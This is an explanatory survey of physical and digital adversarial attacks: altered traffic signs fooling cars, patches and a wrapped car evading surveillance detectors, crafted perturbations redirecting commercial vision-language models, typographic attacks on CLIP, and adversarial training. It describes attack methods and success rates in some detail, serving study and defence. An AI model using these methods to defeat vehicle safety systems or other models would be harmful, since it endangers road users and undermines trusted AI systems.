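Suppose a car detects signs from 30 metres, drives at 10 metres per second and needs one second to store a sign. With three segments, k is 1. If an attack succeeds in 90, 90 and 50 percent of frames in the three segments, its average success rate is 77 percent. Its estimated success rate is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5, or about 41 percent, for hiding a sign and 1 − 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 99.5 percent, for a false sign.

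The researchers then reprinted the stop-sign attacks, tested them outdoors against research detectors, and applied the metric for hiding. They averaged over speeds of 25 to 35 mph and storage times of 0.05 to 1 second.

| Hiding attack | Average success per frame | Estimated success per drive |
|---|---|---|
| RP2, on the detector it was designed for | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB, on the detector it was designed for | 87.1% | 45.1% |
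| FTE, on the detector it was designed for | 47.5% | 5.2% |
| All three, average over six other detectors | 39.1% | 12.6% |

RP2's results show why the average success rate is misleading. The attack hid the sign in nearly every frame taken from more than 20 metres away, but in only 10 percent of frames taken from 5 to 10 metres away. A car that remembers the signs it has detected would almost certainly recognise the sign at that range, so the attack's success at longer distances would not matter.

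Memory is a plausible cause of the low rate, because the estimate of 12.6 percent for unfamiliar detectors is close to the 6.67 percent on real cars. It cannot be the only cause, because the one car without this memory also recognised the stop sign in all six combinations. The stickers may not have transferred to that car's model. Wang and colleagues also could not explain why another car's stop-sign recognition was more vulnerable than many research models. They suggested that its manufacturer might have tuned it to avoid false alarms, or that newer model designs take a long time to reach production cars.

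### Making a false sign appear

If memory helps attacks that produce false signs, those attacks should do better on real cars. SIB has one version that hides signs and another that produces false ones. On the detector SIB was designed for, the hiding version succeeded in about three times as many frames as the false-sign version. But the estimated success rate per drive was higher for false signs, at 87.6 percent compared with 45.1 percent for hiding. On other detectors, the estimates were 64.2 percent for false signs and 12.4 percent for hiding.

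Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, tested false signs on the built-in sign recognition systems of two cars from leading brands. Two of the researchers had also worked on the parking-roof tests. Their method, DiffSign, uses a text-to-image model, which gradually turns random noise into a picture that fits a description. As the picture forms, the attack adjusts it to raise a detector's confidence that it contains the target sign. The attack also steers the picture away from telltale features such as the word "STOP", so the result can pass for street art or an advertisement. Some designs contain pandas. An attacker could put one of these pictures on a billboard or the back of a van without touching a real sign.

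The researchers computed the pictures on YOLO v5 and printed them as posters 60 centimetres square. The pictures were meant to make the cars display either a 5 km/h speed limit or a "Children Crossing" warning. The team drove each car past a poster ten times for each scenario, with the poster either straight ahead or to one side, while someone in the back seat watched the displays. The cars displayed the false sign on 97 percent of the drives. After each drive, the team moved the car away from the site and made sure its memory had cleared, so that one success could not carry over to the next run.

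This is much stronger evidence of a practical weakness than the stickers provided, although it comes from two cars on a sunny afternoon. It is less certain how well the posters would escape attention. Of 121 people surveyed, 21 percent thought a DiffSign picture contained a real sign, compared with 90 percent for an ordinary sign. But only 41 percent thought the pictures were likely to appear in daily life, so many people might find such a poster odd even if they did not mistake it for a real sign.

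A car may also display a false sign without changing how it drives. Wang and colleagues and Ma and colleagues both judged success by what the cars displayed, and neither team reported that a real car braked or failed to stop. Ma and colleagues tested the effect on driving only in a simulator, where their false stop sign made the car stop in all ten runs. A SIB poster never made it stop, because the car recognised the poster only at short range, too late to affect its decision. This qualifies the argument from memory, since one recognised frame may be enough to put a false sign on the display but must come early enough for the car to act on it.

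### A dashcam and a computer

Other tests use a car only to carry the camera. In *ITPATCH*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024) painted signs with fluorescent ink that is almost invisible until an ultraviolet lamp shines on it. An attacker could leave the lamp off until a particular victim approached. The researchers recorded video with the front cameras of a Tesla Model Y on a closed road, then ran research models on the video on a separate computer, so the results do not apply to Tesla's own software.

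The ink worked best in dim light. At 200 lux, it made two detectors detect a stop sign on a blank board in more than 98 percent of frames, and hid real signs in 88 to 92 percent. At 3,000 lux, the success rate for hiding signs fell to between 26 and 31 percent. Ma and colleagues measured about 7,000 lux on a cloudy day and 18,000 on a sunny one, so the attack is suited to dusk and night. Success with false signs also fell when the car went from standing still to 15 km/h, from 98 to 83 percent on one detector and from 91 to 77 percent on the other.

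Some recent tests involve no vehicle. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *The Outline of Deception*, confined the perturbation to a thin band around the edge of a sign, where drivers are less likely to notice it. They printed the altered signs on A4 paper, photographed them with a phone from 0.5 to 1.5 metres and cropped the photographs before classifying them. The attack succeeded in 78.3 percent of cases on the model it was designed for and in 43 to 52 percent on three others. These conditions are easier than those of the 2017 drive-by test, and because the photographs were cropped, the model again did not have to find the sign.

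Researchers carried out all of these attacks as experiments. Wang and colleagues kept their altered signs out of sight of public roads and reported their findings to the manufacturers. The success rates measure what an attacker could achieve under the tested conditions, not how often, if at all, anyone has used such signs maliciously in traffic.

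## The patterned car driven past a surveillance camera

Flock Safety sells cameras to police departments across the United States, which use them to photograph passing vehicles and check licence plates against databases. In August 2026 Bill Swearingen, a security specialist from Kansas City, said that a car covered in one of his computer-generated patterns had driven past a Flock camera without the camera's software registering a vehicle. Swearingen only needed the software to miss the car, whereas Eykholt and colleagues had wanted a classifier to label a stop sign as a speed limit sign.

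### Boxes, scores and a threshold

An object detector can return nothing, whereas a classifier always outputs a class. The classifier's probabilities sum to 1, so an attacker who lowers the probability of "car" must raise that of some other class. Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* that a detector drops every candidate box whose confidence is below a threshold, typically about 0.5. Several boxes often cover the same object, so a further step, non-maximum suppression, keeps the most confident box and deletes those that overlap it heavily.

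Suppose a detector proposes three boxes on a car and the threshold is 0.5:

| | Box 1 | Box 2 | Box 3 | Average | Does the detector report a car? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare car | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.60 | 0.80 | Yes |
| Pattern A | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.35 | Yes |
| Pattern B | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.40 | No |

Pattern A lowers the average score further, but one confident box is enough to detect the car. Many attacks therefore minimise the highest score, as Eykholt and colleagues did to hide stop signs. The score is often "objectness", the probability that a box contains an object of any kind. Yan and colleagues minimise an average, but add terms that push the boxes out of place and disturb non-maximum suppression. They argue that if an attack disrupts only one stage of a detector, the other stages can compensate.

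Whether the attack succeeds also depends on the threshold. If the camera's operator lowered it to 0.3, the detector would report the car with pattern B, but it would also raise more false alarms elsewhere. Researchers therefore often use average precision, which combines results over many thresholds. In the studies of person detectors below, the detector's output on unaltered pictures counts as correct, so the score is 100 without an attack and gets closer to 0 as the attack gets stronger.

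### From a toaster sticker to a T-shirt

Brown, Mané and colleagues introduced the adversarial patch in 2017 as an attack on classifiers. They photographed a banana on a table, and the classifier VGG16 labelled the picture "banana" with 97 percent confidence. When they put a colourful printed sticker next to the banana, the label changed to "toaster" with 99 percent confidence. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, summarise the finding as one small region dominating the prediction regardless of the rest of the scene. An attacker can therefore print a patch without knowing where anyone will use it.

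In 2019, Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé applied the idea to the detector YOLO v2, which no longer reported a person when someone held a printed board 40 centimetres square in front of their body. Boing Boing's *A 40cm-square patch that renders you invisible to person-detecting AIs* (2019) quotes their conclusion that minimising objectness gave the most effective patches, and their belief that a T-shirt could make someone "virtually invisible for automatic surveillance cameras". The evidence for the T-shirt claim was thin. *Ethical Testing in the Real World* (2020), a review of how researchers test physical attacks, notes that the team mostly tested by pasting patches into existing photographs, and that it is unclear how they controlled the real-world test or who took part.

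Later measurements confirm the digital part. In *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025) pasted the 2019 patch into a standard collection of photographs of people and found that YOLO v2's average precision fell from 100 to 25.0. A patch of random colours lowered it only to 92.2, so covering part of the body explains little of the effect. Yan and colleagues tested the same method with the same photographs and detector and got 5.7. These figures depend heavily on details of the set-up, and Yan and colleagues found that larger patches worked better.

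Cloth makes the problem harder because it bends as the wearer moves. Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial T-Shirt!*, accounted for that bending when they optimised the pattern. Their shirt fooled YOLO v2 in 74 percent of digital tests and 57 percent of physical ones, whereas an earlier patch printed on a T-shirt succeeded in 18 percent.

### Thirty-one million digital tests

Swearingen's project, noRecognition, began with attempts to defeat individual open-source detectors. According to TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026), it grew into a reinforcement learning model, which improves by trial and error. The model generates a pattern, tests it against detection software, and adjusts it if the software still finds the object. Swearingen said he had run about 31 million tests in a year and the patterns could defeat all 11 open-source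 detection algorithms he had tried. TechSpot adds that the 11 algorithms include software used in systems associated with Flock's plate readers, Axon's police body cameras and the face recognition company Clearview AI.

Swearingen had no single pattern that beat all 11 models. He told Fast Company's *AI security cameras are everywhere. Can these garments scramble them all?* (2026) that he had beaten every model he had tested, but that a pattern which beats one often fails against several others. He said he was still looking for one that works against many at once. Someone walking or driving through a city passes cameras with different software and cannot change patterns between them.

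Results from the 11 models may also have little bearing on cars. hamradio.my's *DarkCogswell* (2026), a second-hand summary of the project's research, lists five person detectors, four face detectors and two models that recognise faces. One of the person detectors came from a commercial surveillance camera's software. In digital tests, patterns covering a whole garment kept it from reporting the person in 148 of 240 cases, or 61.7 percent. If this summary is right, the project's best-documented result concerns simulated people in patterned clothes, and the patterns failed in more than a third of the tests on the camera's detector.

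*The Camouflage Hoodie* (2026), an essay by Tim Green, reports that Swearingen took apart the model file from Flock's cameras, which was a version of YOLO v5. Wang and colleagues did not have this kind of access to the commercial cars they tested. If Swearingen used that file to design the car's pattern, his test was closer to a white-box attack, and success against Flock would be weaker evidence that the pattern works on cameras whose software he had not seen.

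He also has a commercial interest in the result. According to Green, the project sells patterned clothing through the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, where 1,138 people had pledged $194,103 towards a $5,000 goal by 4 September.

### A wrapped body and covered windows

Swearingen presented noRecognition on 7 August at Def Con, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. He and Donut Media, which makes videos about cars, had wrapped a 2009 Toyota Yaris and driven it past a Flock camera. "We proved it was effective," he told the news site TechCrunch. Cluley wrote in *An "invisible" car?* (2026) that the camera had recorded the vehicle but its detection software had logged nothing, although Swearingen had said the wheels were a challenge. The headline of Carscoops' *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota And Flock's Cameras Couldn't Tell* (2026) made the stronger claim that the cameras could not tell it was a car.

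In September, Carscoops' *You Can Hide From Flock's Cameras* described Donut Media's test stage by stage:

| Toyota Yaris | Response of the Flock camera |
|---|---|
| No wrap | Detected a vehicle with over 90 percent confidence |
| Pattern on the body | Still detected it, and at some moments the pattern seemed to have no effect |
| Pattern on the body and the windows | Did not trigger |

These details make the August claim much narrower. The pattern did not hide the car when it covered only the bodywork, and the version that worked also covered windows, which blocked the driver's view through them. It is unclear whether the August and September accounts describe the same drive. TechSpot wrote in August that Donut Media had yet to release its video of the Yaris test, which suggests that they do, but Carscoops presents the car test as a follow-up to an earlier success. If there was only one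 test, the August account left out a failed stage when it used the word "effective".

"Couldn't tell it was a car" is also a stronger claim than the result supports. According to Swearingen, the camera saves a photograph only if its confidence that it has detected a car is at least 75 percent. This figure does not come from Flock. At that threshold, the wrap had to lower the confidence from somewhat above 90 percent to just below 75, so "car" may still have been the most likely classification when the camera did not trigger. Carscoops does not give the confidence for the car with covered windows.

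It is also unclear whether the pattern caused the failure. Windows help make a car recognizable, so covering them with plain vinyl might have had the same effect. The project seems to control for this problem in its digital tests, which, according to hamradio.my, compare every patterned garment with a solid black one of the same size. Carscoops mentions no such comparison for the Yaris. It suggests that the body wrap failed because Flock's cameras also use cues such as the wheels and the car's heat, but gives no source for this explanation.

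Carscoops does not say how many times the car drove past in each condition either. A single pass without triggering the camera would be compatible, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, with a true success rate as low as 5 percent. Ten successes in ten independent passes would raise that lower limit to 74 percent. Carscoops also omits the car's speed, its distance from the camera and the lighting, and neither Carscoops nor Cluley quotes any response from Flock.

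One advantage of the test over most academic work on patches is that it used a commercial surveillance camera instead of a research model on a laptop. The result makes it plausible that a heavily wrapped car can sometimes fall below such a camera's threshold. Carscoops itself called the method "wildly impractical", because a wrap is expensive and anyone looking for the car could spot it immediately. The Yaris still qualifies as an adversarial example under the definition used for the panda and the turtle, since no person would doubt that it is a car.

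### From screen to print

In *Project noRecognition*, Paganini (2026) called the project promising but noted "significant gaps between simulation and real-world use". Controlled studies find the same gap and help explain it.

Part of the loss occurs because fine patterns disappear at a distance, as Lu and colleagues saw with printed stop signs. Shrestha and colleagues give figures for a decal on a vehicle's roof, seen from the air. The decal is 2 metres wide and consists of 256 × 256 coloured cells, and each pixel of the camera covers 5.6 centimetres. The decal therefore fills only about 36 × 36 pixels, and each pixel records the average colour of roughly 7 × 7 cells. Any finer detail is lost before the image reaches the model.

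Bagley and colleagues tried to reduce this loss by building patches from larger blocks of uniform colour. To compare patches fairly, they replaced people with life-sized cardboard cut-outs of celebrities and showed each patch on a screen in front of the cut-out, so that every patch could appear in the same place, at the same angle and under the same light. They filmed from 2 to 9 metres away and from up to 45 degrees to either side, and repeated the tests with a blank screen and with random colours.

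Their patches generally lowered the detector's score more than the 2019 patch did. The effect of all the optimised patches tended to fade with distance, but the scores jumped sharply at some distances. Sometimes a patch still worked at an extreme angle. The cut-outs also became harder to detect at a distance without any patch, so a missed detection from far away is weak evidence that a patch worked unless researchers compare it with the result for the blank screen. In tests with real people who moved and turned, the patches failed in most positions. The patches were shown on a screen, so these results don't account for any effectiveness they would have lost in printing.

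The patches lost more of their effect on models that their designers had not used. In digital tests, one of the new patches lowered the average precision of YOLO v2, the detector it was made for, to 16.3. On the largest version of YOLO v5, the score was 77.8, compared with 88.4 for random colours alone. Bagley and colleagues also tried the patches in the physical set-up on detectors they were not made for, but wrote that the results were "not good enough to be reported". Such admissions are unusual, and papers that leave out these failures would make physical transfer look easier than it is.

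Yan and colleagues are much more optimistic. They report that the detector completely failed to find volunteers who wore their patch in offices and corridors. In their measured tests, they used a printed patch 24 centimetres square, ran 20 trials at each combination of distance and angle, and describe the success rates as high. But the camera was never more than 1.5 metres from the person or more than 30 degrees to one side. They call 1.5 metres a far-range condition for surveillance, although Bagley and colleagues started at 2 metres and a camera on a street pole is usually further away than that. The tests show that a printed patch can work at close range, but not how well it works at the distances where most surveillance cameras operate.

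The attack that works best in digital tests may not work best in physical ones. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, compared a patch on a car's roof with strips laid on the ground around the car. They had full access to the detector, a version of YOLO v3 that they had trained on aerial pictures. In digital tests the strips did best, lowering the objectness score by an average of 85.5 percent. In physical tests the roof patch did better, which Woo and Lee attribute to its being more consistently visible. Simulating fog and other weather during the optimisation did not reliably help.

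Shrestha and colleagues compared every success rate for their roof decals with that of a control decal of the same size, a comparison the Yaris test lacked. They found that most of the apparent success against detectors came from the presence of an object on the roof, whatever its pattern. After they subtracted this effect, the optimised pattern added at most 2.6 percentage points to the success rate against any of the four detectors. It had a larger effect on some segmentation models, which label every pixel of an image instead of drawing boxes.

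They also checked whether a printer's limited colours explain the weakness of physical attacks. They printed and scanned a chart of 216 colours to find out what their printer could produce, then restricted the optimisation to those colours. This weakened the attack on some models but strengthened it on others. When they tested printed decals on real objects, they detected no effect. However, the test was too small to rule out the 12.1 percent success rate that the simulation had predicted, because it could only exclude rates above 13.3 percent.

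## Altered images given to commercial vision-language models

Companies keep the parameters of their largest models secret, so an attacker cannot compute gradients on them. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, found that this secrecy gave some commercial models little protection, although patches designed for one object detector had often failed on others. They computed faint changes on freely available models and added them to 100 photographs. By their measure, OpenAI's GPT-4o then described 95 of the photographs as a different picture chosen by the attackers.

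### From a picture to a description

A vision-language model is a language model that also accepts pictures. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026) outlines the usual design. A vision encoder, itself a neural network, turns the picture into a series of embeddings, and a connecting network converts these into a form the language model can process alongside the user's words. If an attacker can make the encoder produce the embeddings of another picture, the language model will describe that picture.

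Many encoders are vision transformers, which cut the picture into square patches. A picture of 224 × 224 pixels contains 14 × 14 = 196 patches if each is 16 pixels wide. The encoder produces an embedding for each patch and usually one more for the whole picture.

Many vision-language models use an encoder from CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, or a similar one. CLIP pairs an image encoder with a text encoder. Training moves each image's embedding towards the embedding of its own caption and away from those of other captions. CLIP measures closeness by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

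Encoders trained in this way might be expected to resemble one another, since each must place a photograph of a market near the words for a market. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, gave 1,000 captioned photographs to two CLIP models and two open vision-language models, and compared how each encoder arranged the photographs relative to one another. The arrangements were similar in the later layers, though some pairs of layers before the final one matched more closely than the final layers did. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, instead emphasize that ten encoders gave weight to quite different regions of the same picture. Both findings can be true, because encoders may produce similar summaries from different parts of a picture.

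### Why a chosen error is harder to transfer

Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow showed in 2016 that adversarial examples transfer even between different kinds of model, such as neural networks and decision trees. They used surrogate models to fool classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google. In the same year, Liu, Chen and colleagues found that untargeted examples transferred easily between large image classifiers, but targeted ones almost never produced the chosen label on a second model. When the researchers computed targeted examples on several networks together, many did produce the chosen label on another model.

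An untargeted attack only has to move the image out of the region where the model answers correctly, and changes in many directions can do that. A targeted attack has to move the image into one particular region, whose position varies from model to model. Targeted attacks are even harder on vision-language models, because these models have no fixed list of classes and the change has to convey a whole scene.

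Using several surrogate models helps because the parts of their gradients specific to each model partly cancel when averaged. Suppose every model's gradient is the sum of a part common to all models and a part twice as long that is specific to that model, with all these parts at right angles to one another. The cosine similarity between one surrogate's gradient and the target model's is then 0.20. Averaging the gradients of three surrogates raises it to 0.29, and averaging a very large number raises it to 0.45. The common part may come from features that all the models learn from similar data.

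### Matching random crops

Li and colleagues began with the failures of earlier attacks. The perturbations in those attacks were spread almost evenly over the picture, and about a fifth of the commercial models' responses were vague, with words such as "blurry" or "abstract". The new attack looked for the perturbation δ that would

maximise the average of cos(Eⱼ(crop of x + δ), Eⱼ(crop of target))  subject to  ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 16/255,

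where E₁, E₂ and E₃ are three CLIP encoders that serve as surrogates. It works as follows:

1. Cut a random crop covering between half and all of the altered picture, and enlarge it to full size.
2. Do the same with the target picture.
3. Compute both crops' embeddings with each encoder and average the three cosine similarities.
4. Change each value in the crop by 1/255 in the direction that raises this average, without exceeding the budget.
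5. Repeat with new crops, 300 times in all.

When the team matched whole pictures instead, the altered picture came closest to the target on the surrogates but fooled the commercial models least often, because the perturbation had overfitted to the surrogates. Shahgir, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Random Starts*, saw the same pattern when they trained a network to generate perturbations. A version with four times as many parameters matched the surrogates better but transferred worse. Cropping prevents some of this overfitting because each large piece of the picture has to resemble the target by itself, much as the printed turtle's texture had to work from many viewpoints.

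Removing the ensemble of surrogates cut success by about 40 percent, but leaving the target picture uncropped made little difference. The encoders with small patches contributed fine detail, and the one with large patches contributed overall structure.

*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same group, traced a remaining weakness to the fixed grid of patches. A slight shift of the crop changes the content of every patch, so gradients from successive crops were almost at right angles even where the crops overlapped. The follow-up therefore averages the gradients of several crops at each step. If the parts of the gradient specific to each crop are unrelated, averaging ten crops reduces them to about a third of their typical size (1/√10) and leaves the common part intact.

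### Success rates and the judge

The table gives Li and colleagues' success rates from March 2025.

| Model | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 | ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 82% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 11% | 46% | 78% |
| Claude 3.5 | 1% | 5% | 29% |

At 16/255, the best earlier attack, AnyAttack, had success rates of 42, 48 and 23 percent on the same three models. The new attack also succeeded on 95 percent of pictures with GPT-4.5 and 94 percent with the reasoning model o1.

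To score an attempt, the researchers had the attacked model describe both the altered picture and the target picture. A language model then rated the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1, and anything above 0.3 counted as success. This is a low threshold. Jia and colleagues later instructed their own judge, GPT-4o, to give scores from 0.3 to 0.5 to descriptions that share a general theme but are not highly similar.

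Li and colleagues also labelled each target picture by hand with keywords, such as "kid, eating, cake". GPT-4o's descriptions matched at least a quarter of the keywords in 82 percent of cases, at least half in 54 percent and all of them in 13 percent. An older attack called AttackVLM succeeded at most 2 percent of the time under the same rule, so the judge did not accept just any description. The perturbations usually redirected the descriptions to the target's subject or theme, but seldom to all its details.

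Stricter thresholds greatly reduce measured success rates. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (May 2026) counts an attack as successful only if it scores at least 0.9. At that threshold, Li and colleagues' attack succeeds between 0.3 and 3.1 percent of the time on commercial models, and the paper's own attack between 3.3 and 15 percent. The threshold may be too high, since two people's descriptions of the same photograph might not reach it.

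Nie and colleagues asked six commercial models questions about the content of the original pictures, which avoided the need to judge similarity. The models' average accuracy fell from 60.7 percent on unaltered pictures to 16.1 percent on altered ones. This shows that the models missed much of the original content, but it doesn't show that they described the target instead.

### The models of 2026

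Li and colleagues' attack has become less effective on newer GPT and Gemini models, but not on newer Claude models. Jia and colleagues repeated it on 1,000 pairs of pictures, with a threshold of 0.5. In October 2026 they reported success rates of 28.5 percent on GPT-5.5, 30.9 percent on Gemini 3.5 Flash and 53.5 percent on Claude Opus 4.8. The higher threshold explains some of the fall on GPT and Gemini. The rate on Claude rose from 29 percent despite the higher threshold, perhaps partly because Jia and colleagues used five surrogates instead of three.

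Newer attacks succeed more often on all three companies' models. Nie and colleagues match embeddings from several late layers, not only the last, and use captions. Jia and colleagues match groups of patches and vary the picture's brightness and colour balance during optimisation. Without that variation, their average success rate on six commercial models fell from 85.5 to 67.5 percent in a test with 100 pairs. Shahgir and colleagues start an existing attack from a perturbation that their trained network generates, instead of from random noise. All the results below use a budget of 16/255 and a threshold of 0.5.

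| Attack | Published | GPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | September 2026 | GPT-5.4: 77.2% | Claude 4.6: 81.6% | Gemini 3.1: 80.9% |
| Jia and colleagues | October 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol: 61.4% | Opus 5: 75.6% | 3.7 Flash: 81.2% |
| Shahgir and colleagues | November 2026 | GPT-6.1 Sol: 36.8% | Opus 5.5: 72.1% | Gemini 4 Argon: 50.7% |

The falling rates do not show that models are becoming more robust, because the attacks and some of the pictures differ from row to row. Zhao and colleagues, who first posted their paper in February 2026 and later added newer models, report rates of 61 percent on GPT-6.1 Sol, 60 percent on GPT-6 Astra and 97 percent on Claude Sonnet 5.5. When Shahgir and colleagues used a different collection of photographs, ObjectNet, their rates fell to 17.3 percent for GPT-6.1 Sol, 49.6 percent for Opus 5.5 and 36.1 percent for Gemini 4 Argon.

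Comparisons that keep the attack fixed are more informative, and they show no consistent trend. The success rate of Jia and colleagues' attack fell from 69.6 percent on GPT-5.5 to 61.4 percent on GPT-5.6 Sol, and from 82.2 percent on Claude Opus 4.8 to 75.6 percent on Opus 5, but it rose from 77.6 percent on Gemini 3.5 Flash to 81.2 percent on 3.7 Flash. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (May 2026) also reports a higher rate on the newer model, with 69.2 percent on Claude 4.6 and 76.5 percent on Claude 4.7.

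Querying a closed commercial model before attacking it seems to raise the success rate only a little. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy covered parts of a picture and used a model's answers to decide where to put the perturbation. Their best success rate in October 2026 was 97 percent when they queried the commercial model itself and 93 percent when they queried only an open model.

More reasoning does not reliably help either. Nie and colleagues' attack had a success rate of 64 percent on GPT-5.5 without reasoning and 70 percent with high reasoning effort. Li and colleagues suggested in 2025 that reasoning happens only in text, after the encoder has misrepresented the picture.

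### Twice the usual budget

The main results allow changes of up to 16/255, twice the standard limit for CIFAR-10. A careful observer could probably see some of these perturbations, since the election security experts put the limit of visibility at 16/255. When Nie and colleagues amplified their perturbations, outlines of objects from the target picture appeared. The perturbations may therefore be partly a faint image of the target, which people overlook because the original picture dominates.

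Attacks still work with a budget of 8/255, but less often, and the highest published success rates depend on a larger budget. Nie and colleagues' average success rate on six commercial models was 81.4 percent at 16/255, 67.3 percent at 12/255 and 47.7 percent at 8/255. On six open models, Shahgir and colleagues' rate fell from 69.0 percent to 25.4 percent when they halved the budget. In these two studies, halving the budget removed between two fifths and two thirds of the successes.

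Altered images also keep much of their effect after simple processing. In Jia and colleagues' test with 100 pairs, JPEG compression lowered the attack's average success rate on six commercial models from 85.5 to 80.3 percent. A median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, lowered it to 60.5 percent. The best of the six defences, a neural network designed to remove perturbations, lowered it to 58.7 percent.

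### Models that resist

In March 2025, Claude 3.5 was by far the hardest of the three models to fool, and GPT-4o was the easiest. By November 2026, the order had reversed, with Shahgir and colleagues fooling Claude Opus 5.5 about twice as often as GPT-6.1 Sol. A plausible reason is that some encoders resemble the surrogates more closely than others, but outsiders cannot check this while companies keep their encoders secret.

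Resistance to one attack is also a poor predictor of resistance to another. Seed 2.0 was the most resistant of the 24 models that Nie and colleagues tested. Li and colleagues' attack succeeded against it only 12.6 percent of the time, but Nie and colleagues' own attack, using the same three surrogate models and budget, succeeded 49.2 percent of the time.

### One perturbation for many pictures

All these attacks compute a new perturbation for each picture. In 2017, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues showed that a single perturbation could make an image classifier mislabel most pictures. Their method goes through a set of pictures one at a time. Whenever the current perturbation fails to change a prediction, the method adds the smallest further change that succeeds, then brings the total back within the size limit. The final perturbation also works on pictures outside the set, and often on other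 classifiers.

Making many pictures pass for one chosen picture is harder, because the same perturbation has to work whatever each picture contains. AnyAttack tries to do this by computing the perturbation from the target alone. Its success rate was 42 percent on GPT-4o in Li and colleagues' test, but only 0.9 percent on GPT-5.5 in Jia and colleagues' test and 0.4 percent on Shahgir and colleagues' six open models. The stricter threshold may explain part of this gap. *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization* (January 2026) describes itself as the first study of universal targeted attacks on closed commercial models.

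### The apple labelled "iPod"

A visible word can mislead an encoder without any optimisation. In March 2021, OpenAI researchers taped a paper label reading "iPod" to an apple, and CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. According to Gizmodo, CLIP gave this answer with higher confidence than it had given the correct answer without the label. The researchers' paper, *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, includes a picture of a meerkat with "iPod" written across it eight times. CLIP assigned 95.5 percent to "iPod" and 0.2 percent to "meerkat".

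The researchers called this a typographic attack. The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans* attributes the weakness to CLIP's joint training on pictures and text. Because CLIP learned to match pictures with words, a written word can count as evidence of the object it names. Symbols can have the same effect. Several dollar signs on a picture of a poodle made CLIP classify the dog as a piggy bank.

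This attack requires only a pen, with no gradient, surrogate model or budget. Anyone who reads the label can also see where the wrong answer came from. Li and colleagues' perturbations contain no readable word, so a person looking at the picture has no such clue.

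## The contest to build a robust classifier for CIFAR-10

An ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier has no resistance to L∞ perturbations of 8/255. Salvatore and colleagues tested a common design, WideResNet-28-10, which classified 94.78 percent of the unaltered test images correctly and none of the attacked ones. Since 2017, researchers have competed to raise accuracy on attacked images, called robust accuracy, at this perturbation size. According to Bunzel's *VanillaBench* (2026), the highest robust accuracy on the main public leaderboard is 75.28 percent, set in 2024.

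### Training on attacked images

Mądry and colleagues wrote the goal as two optimisation problems, one inside the other. They looked for the parameters θ that

minimise E[ max loss(θ, x + δ, y) ]  where the maximum covers every δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε,

and E is the average over images x and their true classes y. The inner problem is the attacker's, to find the permitted perturbation that raises the loss most. The outer problem is ordinary training, except that the loss comes from the attacked image. If the inner maximum is low enough for an image, no permitted perturbation can change its classification.

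Adversarial training solves this approximately:

1. Take a batch of training images.
2. Attack each image with PGD, using the network's current parameters. Mądry and colleagues took seven steps of 2/255 within a budget of 8/255.
3. Compute the loss on the attacked images, keeping their true labels.
4. Change the parameters slightly to lower that loss.
5. Take the next batch and attack it afresh, because the network has changed and old perturbations may no longer be the worst ones.

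This might not work, because lowering the loss for one perturbation could raise it for another. Danskin's theorem, an older result in optimisation, states that for smooth functions the gradient at the worst perturbation also gives a direction that reduces the maximum loss. Neural networks are not perfectly smooth, and PGD finds the worst perturbation only approximately, but in the experiments the loss on attacked images fell steadily.

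The network also had to be large. Small networks that could learn the task from ordinary images failed to learn it under PGD training and assigned every image to the same class. Mądry and colleagues explain that a robust boundary has to avoid the whole box of permitted variants around each image, so it needs a more complicated shape. For CIFAR-10 they made the layers of a standard network ten times wider.

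PGD lowered this network's accuracy from 87.3 to 45.8 percent. Examples transferred from other networks did less damage. PGD examples made on an ordinarily trained copy of the network left its accuracy almost unchanged, at 86.0 percent, while those made on a second adversarially trained copy lowered it to 64.2 percent.

### The price in computation and accuracy

Each PGD step requires another forward and backward pass through the network. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, calculated that the usual ten-step attack makes a training step take nine times as much computation. In *Ignition Phase*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) reduced the total computation by 8 to 25 percent by starting with ordinary training and adding the attacks later.

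Replacing PGD with the single-step FGSM saves far more computation but can fail completely, because the network may learn to resist only the single-step attack. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports that a WideResNet-28-10 trained on FGSM examples had a robust accuracy of 61.58 percent at a budget of 4/255. At 8/255, the same method produced a network that classified 84.89 percent of unaltered images correctly and 0.00 percent of attacked ones.

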